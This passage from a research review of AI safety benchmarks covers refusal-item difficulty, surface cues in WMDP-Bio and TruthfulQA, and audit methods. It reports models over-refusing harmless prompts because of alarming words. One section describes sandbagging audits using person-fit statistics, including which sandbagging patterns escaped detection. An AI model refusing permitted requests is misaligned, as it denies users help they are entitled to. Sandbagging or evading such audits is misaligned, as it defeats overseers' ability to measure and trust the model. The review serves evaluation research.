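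The difficulty of some items also differed by developer. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability, 13 of the 398 items were clearly easier for one company's models than for the other's. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one such item remained. The samples were small (21 and 11 models). Still, both companies' models see the same wording, so no surface measure could have predicted a difference between them.

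These results rule out a single ordering for a suite that mixes harmful and harmless requests. One scale may still fit a set of direct harmful requests fairly well, and a text statistic could in principle track it, but whether any does is unknown. None of the three IRT studies tested a text measure, and no published study seems to have correlated all four surface measures (readability, lexical rarity, perplexity and length) with IRT difficulty on refusal items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues release the materials behind their analysis, so the comparison should take little work. It would have to analyse harmful and harmless requests separately and hold the topic constant.

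### Predicting unstable refusals

The closest evidence on harmful requests comes from a study of how consistently models refuse them. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words). Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all receive the same label for 18 to 28 percent of the requests.

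Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the most common label, and tried to predict instability from eight simple text features. The features included the number of words, characters and sentences, the average word length, and a count of sensitive terms such as "bomb". The predictor had an AUC of 0.73, so it gives a random unstable request a higher risk score than a random stable one 73 percent of the time.

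Responses were steadier for requests with sensitive terms (correlation 0.18) and less steady for requests with several sentences (correlation −0.21). Each feature alone accounts for only 3 or 4 percent of the variation in stability.

Topic may explain much of the predictor's success. Larsen classed 112 requests as concerning copyright, and 100 of them (89 percent) were unstable. Llama 3.1 8B had only about 125 unstable requests in total. On these figures, a predictor based only on whether a request concerned copyright would have an AUC of about 0.89, well above the 0.73 for the eight text features. The features may mainly detect the style of copyright requests, much as length seemed to predict difficulty in the medical benchmark because of the mix of sources.

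Instability also differs from difficulty, because a harmful request that a model always answers is perfectly stable even though the model fails it every time. The two are related in Larsen's data because the models refuse most requests, so the unstable requests are mainly those they sometimes answer. Within each model, the rank correlation between a request's stability and its rate of full compliance was between −0.47 and −0.70. For a model that usually complied, the correlation would probably be positive.

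Unstable responses also make measured difficulty less reliable. At temperature zero, where chance plays almost no role, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five in 98.7 percent of cases, compared with 90.3 percent at the highest temperature. The judge's labels can vary even when the responses don't. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one response per item at temperature zero, which avoids most of the variation in responses but not the variation in the judge's labels.

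### Harmless requests with alarming words

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), an early study of wording and refusal, looked for words that predicted which prompts ChatGPT would refuse. In its sample of Quora questions, the strongest predictors included "trump", "stupid", and plural names of groups such as "girls" and "muslims". But the sample came from a collection of insincere questions, so these words may have been signs of a hostile question rather than the cause of the refusal.

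XSTest, a benchmark published in 2024, was built to separate alarming wording from unsafe requests. It has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) notes that the safe prompts use language similar to that of unsafe requests. A model that responds only to wording will treat both sets alike and therefore do badly on one of them.

In *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured how single words affect refusal. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters on harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model tended to refuse. In every prompt, they replaced one ordinary word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most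 2 points. In a related experiment on safe XSTest prompts, the replacement had a statistically significant effect in seven of the eight models.

Because the request stayed the same, differences in topic can't explain the result, so it is better evidence than Larsen's correlations that wording itself can make a refusal item harder. One weakness is that language models, rather than people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

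The usual surface measures would miss most of this effect. The question about weeds has 10 words and 12 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 2.5. Replacing "kill" with "remove" adds a syllable and raises the grade to 3.7. The question is now harder to read according to the formula, although a model that reacts to "kill" would be more likely to answer it. The word count is unchanged, and both words are common.

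A count of alarming words seems more promising, but someone has to decide which words are alarming. For each of eight models, Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how far adding the word to a prompt moved the model's internal state in the direction associated with refusal. Rank correlations between models were between 0.29 and 0.81, and only 60 words were in the top 1 percent for all eight.

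Even for one model, the ranking of words depended on the surrounding prompts. Zhang and colleagues ranked the words for Qwen3.5-4B twice, once with harmless prompts that it usually refused and once with harmless prompts that it almost always answered. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile in the first to the 70th in the second. A fixed list of alarming words would therefore be a rough guide at best.

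Safety training probably creates many of these associations. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines harmless wording in harmful training examples, such as the phrasing that remains after the openly harmful words are removed. Harmless requests that the models refused were closer to such wording in the models' internal representations than harmless requests that they answered.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested how keywords affect refusals by varying the training data. Every version used the same 256 harmful requests, but each added a standard refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses that contained a chosen keyword. The trained models then received 50 harmless but suspicious-looking requests for each keyword. The results indicate that repetitive refusal statements and their association with particular words affect false refusals. Whether a word triggers a false refusal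 can therefore depend on the model's training examples.

### Valid measure or fault in the model?

Alarming wording is arguably a valid source of difficulty, because measured difficulty is how often a group of models fails, whatever the reason. If "kill" makes models fail the question about weeds, that question is harder for them than the version with "remove". An over-refusal test is also meant to measure whether models can look past such words, so an alarming word plays the same role in it as a rare word in a vocabulary test.

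But the same fact also reflects a fault in the models. The two versions call for the same help, and a competent gardener would find them equally easy to answer. If a developer changes the training data so that a model no longer reacts to "kill", the difference in difficulty disappears for that model, even though the text hasn't changed. Alarming words can therefore help predict which harmless items current models will fail, but they don't make the task more demanding. Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on what an evaluator wants to do with the measured difficulty.

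Counting alarming words is a reasonable way to find candidate items for a test of over-refusal, provided that the builder then checks them against models' answers. The builder should not remove items because their wording looks too difficult, or replace every alarming word with a neutral one, because either change would raise scores without changing the models' behaviour.

A model that refuses a harmful request because it recognises one alarming word gets the same credit as a model that understands what is wrong with the request, so a high pass rate on alarmingly worded requests could reflect either keyword recognition or good judgement. Larsen found a weak correlation between sensitive terms and more consistent refusals. This fits with models reacting to keywords, but openly harmful requests may also be easier to recognise by their meaning.

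XSTest's main strength is that it tests safe and unsafe requests with similar vocabulary, which separates these explanations. A keyword filter would do well on the unsafe half and badly on the safe half. The two scores have to be reported separately, because in an average, gains on the unsafe half from stricter refusal can hide losses on the safe half. Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators control the vocabulary of safety tests, since refusal rates depend partly on which words the prompts contain. Evaluators could do this by balancing the words across harmful and harmless items, which would keep the harmless items with alarming words that expose keyword-based refusals.

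### Audits that depend on the order of items

The order of difficulty matters most when auditors use it to check whether a model's answers are plausible. Normally, a model that passes hard items also passes most easy ones. Chen, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents*, describe how educational testers look for exceptions. The simplest method counts Guttman errors, which are cases where someone fails an easy item but passes a harder one. Person-fit statistics refine this by using the probabilities from an IRT model. A common one is

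l_z = Σ w(u − P) / √(Σ w²P(1 − P)), with w = log(P / (1 − P))

where u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted chance of passing. A strongly negative value means that the pattern of answers is unlikely for a test-taker of that ability.

Suppose two models each pass two of four items. The discriminations are all 1, and the estimated ability of both models is 0:

| Item | Difficulty b | Chance of passing | Model A | Model B |
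|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 88% | pass | fail |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | pass | fail |
| 3 | 1 | 27% | fail | pass |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | fail | pass |
| l_z | | | 0.9 | −4.5 |

The two models have the same score, but only model B looks suspicious. If the auditor had used a text statistic that reversed the items' order of difficulty, the l_z values would be swapped and model A would look suspicious instead of model B. A count of alarming words could cause this reversal if the auditor learned from harmful requests that these words make items easier, then applied the rule to harmless ones. If the statistic carried no information and the auditor gave all four items a difficulty of 0, every w would be zero and l_z could not distinguish the models.

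Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. They created artificial cases by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only for items with a trigger phrase. The audit used 196 direct requests from HarmBench and a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of 171 ordinary models.

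The audit flagged 90 percent of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97 percent of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35 percent of the runs with extra caution throughout. A model that becomes stricter on every item looks much like an ordinary strict model. To catch it, the auditor needs an earlier estimate of its ability. Comparing that estimate with the current one flagged 84 percent of these runs. Each of the three groups had only about 30 runs. The models were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade the audit might be harder to catch.

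These results relied on difficulties estimated from many models' answers, and the method works less well when the difficulties are less accurate. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of a corrected version of l_z. When the share of careless test-takers in that study rose from 10 to 30 percent, the largest error in the difficulty parameter rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the largest error in discrimination rose from 1.5 to 2.5, and the detection rate fell from 96 to 76 percent. Difficulties guessed from a weakly correlated text statistic would usually be off by much more than 0.4.

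An honest model can also produce an unlikely pattern. If an auditor puts all of HarmBench on one difficulty scale, a model that handles direct requests well but reproduces copyrighted text may fail supposedly easy items and pass hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced this risk by using only direct requests. Outside refusal tests, *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 71 models answered medical questions, some models' success depended little on the difficulty of the question, which could make them look suspicious even if they were not trying to deceive.

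A model flagged for possible sandbagging on an over-refusal test may react to different words than the models used to estimate item difficulty. An auditor can check this by replacing the alarming words in the harmless items with neutral synonyms and running each item several times. If the model then answers easy items it had refused, its reaction to the wording is a more likely explanation than sandbagging.

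## Dangerous-knowledge and truthfulness tests that surface cues can answer

Some safety tests measure what a model knows, or whether it repeats common falsehoods, instead of whether it refuses. Most of them use multiple-choice questions, which have a weakness that no measure of the question's text can reveal. The question may be full of specialist terms while the answer options give the answer away. Here is an invented botany item:

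What is the principal physiological function of stomatal guard cells in xerophytic angiosperms?

A. Storing starch
B. Anchoring the roots
C. Opening and closing pores so that the leaf takes in carbon dioxide without losing too much water
D. Attracting pollinators

The question contains several rare words and has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 15.8, which is university level. Someone who understands none of those words can still answer correctly by picking the longest option, C. Its length is a surface cue, a feature of wording or length that reveals the expected answer to people without the relevant knowledge.

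### The longest option in WMDP-Bio

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a public test covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so specialists wrote questions about preliminary, neighbouring or component topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that reviewers considered sensitive. The whole set has 4,157 four-option questions and cost more than $200,000. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions in the version that later studies use.

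The test is meant to measure hazardous knowledge and to check whether methods for making a model forget it work. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. Developers still use the test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Bio scores of 78.1 to 86.4 percent for four open models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry part, with the caution that scores on a forced-choice test don't directly establish a capability for misuse.

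A high score is evidence of knowledge only if the questions can't be answered without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier reported 42 percent. The difference may come from how each team measured length or handled ties. A third paper, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), gives half a point when the right answer is one of two equally long options. The 2024 paper also found that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear.

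Correct answers may be longer because true statements often need qualifications that wrong options don't. The expert reviewers could easily have missed the difference in length, because a long correct answer looks unremarkable in a single question.

### What a giveaway does to scores and difficulties

Suppose that a share s of the items give their answers away and a solver guesses the rest, choosing among n options. The expected score is

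score = s + (1 − s) / n

With four options and s = 0.28, the score is 0.46. Picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio therefore scores the same as knowing the answers to 28 percent of the questions and guessing the others.

Solvers who know more gain less from the cue. If a solver knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks the longest option on the rest, the score is k + (1 − k) × 0.46, assuming the cue works equally well on the questions the solver doesn't know.

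| Share of answers known | Score if the solver guesses the rest | Score if the solver picks the longest option on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 94.6% |

The cue adds 21 points to the score of a solver with no relevant knowledge but only 2 to the score of one with nearly complete knowledge, so it raises weaker models' scores more and narrows the gap between models. An evaluator who sees a score of 73 percent and corrects only for random guessing would conclude that the model can answer 64 percent of the questions from knowledge, when the true figure is 50 percent.

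The cue also distorts the difficulty of single items. Suppose 20 percent of models know the answer to each of two four-option questions. Of the other models, half pick the longest option and half guess at random. If the longest option is correct, the solve rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 70 percent. If the longest option is wrong, the solve rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 30 percent. For models with an ability of 0, these rates correspond to difficulties of −0.85 and 0.85 in the one-parameter IRT model, a gap of 1.7 units between questions whose answers are known by equally many models.

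Both figures are correct, since models do get the first question right more often. But a solve rate or an IRT difficulty shows only that a question is easy, not why. An analyst who compared these difficulties with the vocabulary of the questions might conclude that specialist terms don't make questions harder, when models could actually pick the answer from the options without knowing the terms. A longest-option cue might also help explain why Kordi and colleagues found that questions with longer answers were easier in MMLU-Pro.

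An item's discrimination may hint at whether surface cues can answer it. If weak models exploit a cue as well as strong ones do, the item will separate them poorly. But if strong models are better at spotting the cue, the item will have high discrimination and look like a good item.

### Two repairs

O'Brien and colleagues needed a test without such cues to find out whether removing documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps that knowledge out of the model. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered data.

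For their first repair, they gave three other models the answer options without the questions. These models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 percent, and all three were right on 405 questions. Three models guessing independently at random would all have been right on about 20. Even if they had always picked the same random option, they would have been right on only about 318. Removing the 405 questions left a "robust" set of 868.

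| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

All the scores are lower on the robust set, but strong filtering still removes a little under half of the above-chance score, as it does on the full set. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't seem to explain the filtered models' lower scores, because extra practice with the format raised the robust-set scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about 2 points each.

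The strongly filtered model still gets 49 percent of the removed questions right, which suggests that the answer options help even a model that has read little of the relevant biology. But the unfiltered model does 24 points better on them. Both models should be able to use formal cues such as length, so much of the gap probably comes from knowledge of biology. The three models that saw only the options may have recognised the one true statement among them, or these questions may cover better-known facts. Either way, some of the removed questions probably do test knowledge.

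It also left some cues in place. The three models' scores imply an average of about 30 percent on the robust set with the questions hidden, still slightly above chance.

The second repair prevents the model from comparing options. The model receives the question with one answer at a time, and the evaluator counts the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity gives short answers no automatic advantage. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make sense only with all the options visible, such as those with the option "Both A and C". The filtered models scored at about chance on the remaining 1,076 questions.

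This suggests that much of the filtered models' remaining success on the multiple-choice version came from comparing options. However, the version that prevents this comparison is also harder, because a model may know a fact and still assign a low probability to the right answer due to its phrasing. A score at chance level therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

A failed experiment provides further evidence that the test contains surface cues. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, expecting their scores to fall, but the scores often rose. Because false texts shouldn't teach true facts, the researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit the cues.

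### True answers that say "no"

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) has 817 questions in 38 categories that test whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other, so a solver could rule them out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent without seeing the question. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* describes the benchmark developers' response, a version with only two answers per question.

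With two options there is no odd one out, but other cues remain. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a logistic regression to separate the true and false answers in the 790 pairs of the new version. It used six features: the number of negation words, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words such as "probably", the number of words, their average length, and the share of distinct words. On pairs held out of training, it labelled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. By the giveaway formula, this is the accuracy expected if 38 percent of the answers revealed whether they were true.

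Most of the signal comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC drops to 0.592. True answers contain more negation because the questions are about misconceptions. If someone asks what happens to people who walk under a ladder, the true answer is "nothing in particular".

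Namjoo and colleagues propose a cleaning method called Audit-Prune. It gives each pair of answers a score,

b = Σ |β| × |Δ|

where Δ is the standardised difference between the true and the false answer on a feature, and β is the weight that the regression gives to the feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole, so a pair with a high score strongly reinforces the cue. The method removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the regression and repeats this until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then puts back any pairs that don't push the AUC over the limit.

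This left 476 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2 percent. The ranking of 14 open models on these pairs correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full set, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. The cleaning also changed the mix of topics, because some topics tend to call for negative answers. Only 6 of 22 pairs on superstitions remain, compared with 14 of 16 on misquotations. A low AUC is also evidence only about these six features. Namjoo and colleagues cite a study in which a language model trained to answer without seeing the question scored 83 percent on the two-answer version.

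They also checked whether IRT would have removed the cue. Other researchers had used IRT to choose a small set of TruthfulQA questions to stand in for the whole benchmark. In 95 of these questions, the six features separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as in the full set.

HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, is more vulnerable to surface cues than TruthfulQA. The same six features reach an AUC of 0.973 on it, mainly because the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

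### Controls that hide the question

An options-only control scores a solver that is given the answer options but not the question. The solver can be a fixed rule, such as picking the longest option, or a language model. A fixed rule has no knowledge of the subject, so if it beats chance, the cue must be in the form of the answers. But it detects only the cues its designer thought of. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Picking the longest option scored 27.8 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3 percent from the options alone.

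A model's success is harder to interpret. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling, which takes knowledge the question may well be meant to test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning that models wrote when shown only the options. On school science questions, when a model tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the original in 83 percent of the cases where it answered correctly and 9 percent of those where it didn't. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, and the researchers treat it only as soft evidence.

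The control also has to account for a model's tendency to favor one answer option. In Ovcharov's test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent without the questions, which looks better than chance. Almost all of that score came from favoring option A, which the model chose 92 percent of the time and which was correct for 29 percent of those questions.

A test can pass the control with one model and fail it with another. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of eight random option orders. With the question text hidden, Haiku scored 20.4 percent on the remaining 8,128 items, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent. The robust version of WMDP-Bio may have the same problem, since the three models used to filter it are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

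A strong cue in a test doesn't show that a particular model relied on it. When Li, Pan and colleagues applied their forgetting method to Zephyr-7B, the model's WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, far below the 46 percent it could have scored by always picking the longest option. TruthfulQA's developers found that models scored very similarly on the old and new multiple-choice versions, which suggests that the models had made little use of the odd-one-out cue.

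An evaluator can test whether a model relies on a cue by changing the cue, for example by lengthening the wrong options without making them true. If the model's score drops, it was probably using length. But it may still be able to answer some of the questions without that cue. In the question about guard cells, a botanist and someone who always picks the longest option would both choose C. The evaluator could tell them apart by asking the question without any options.
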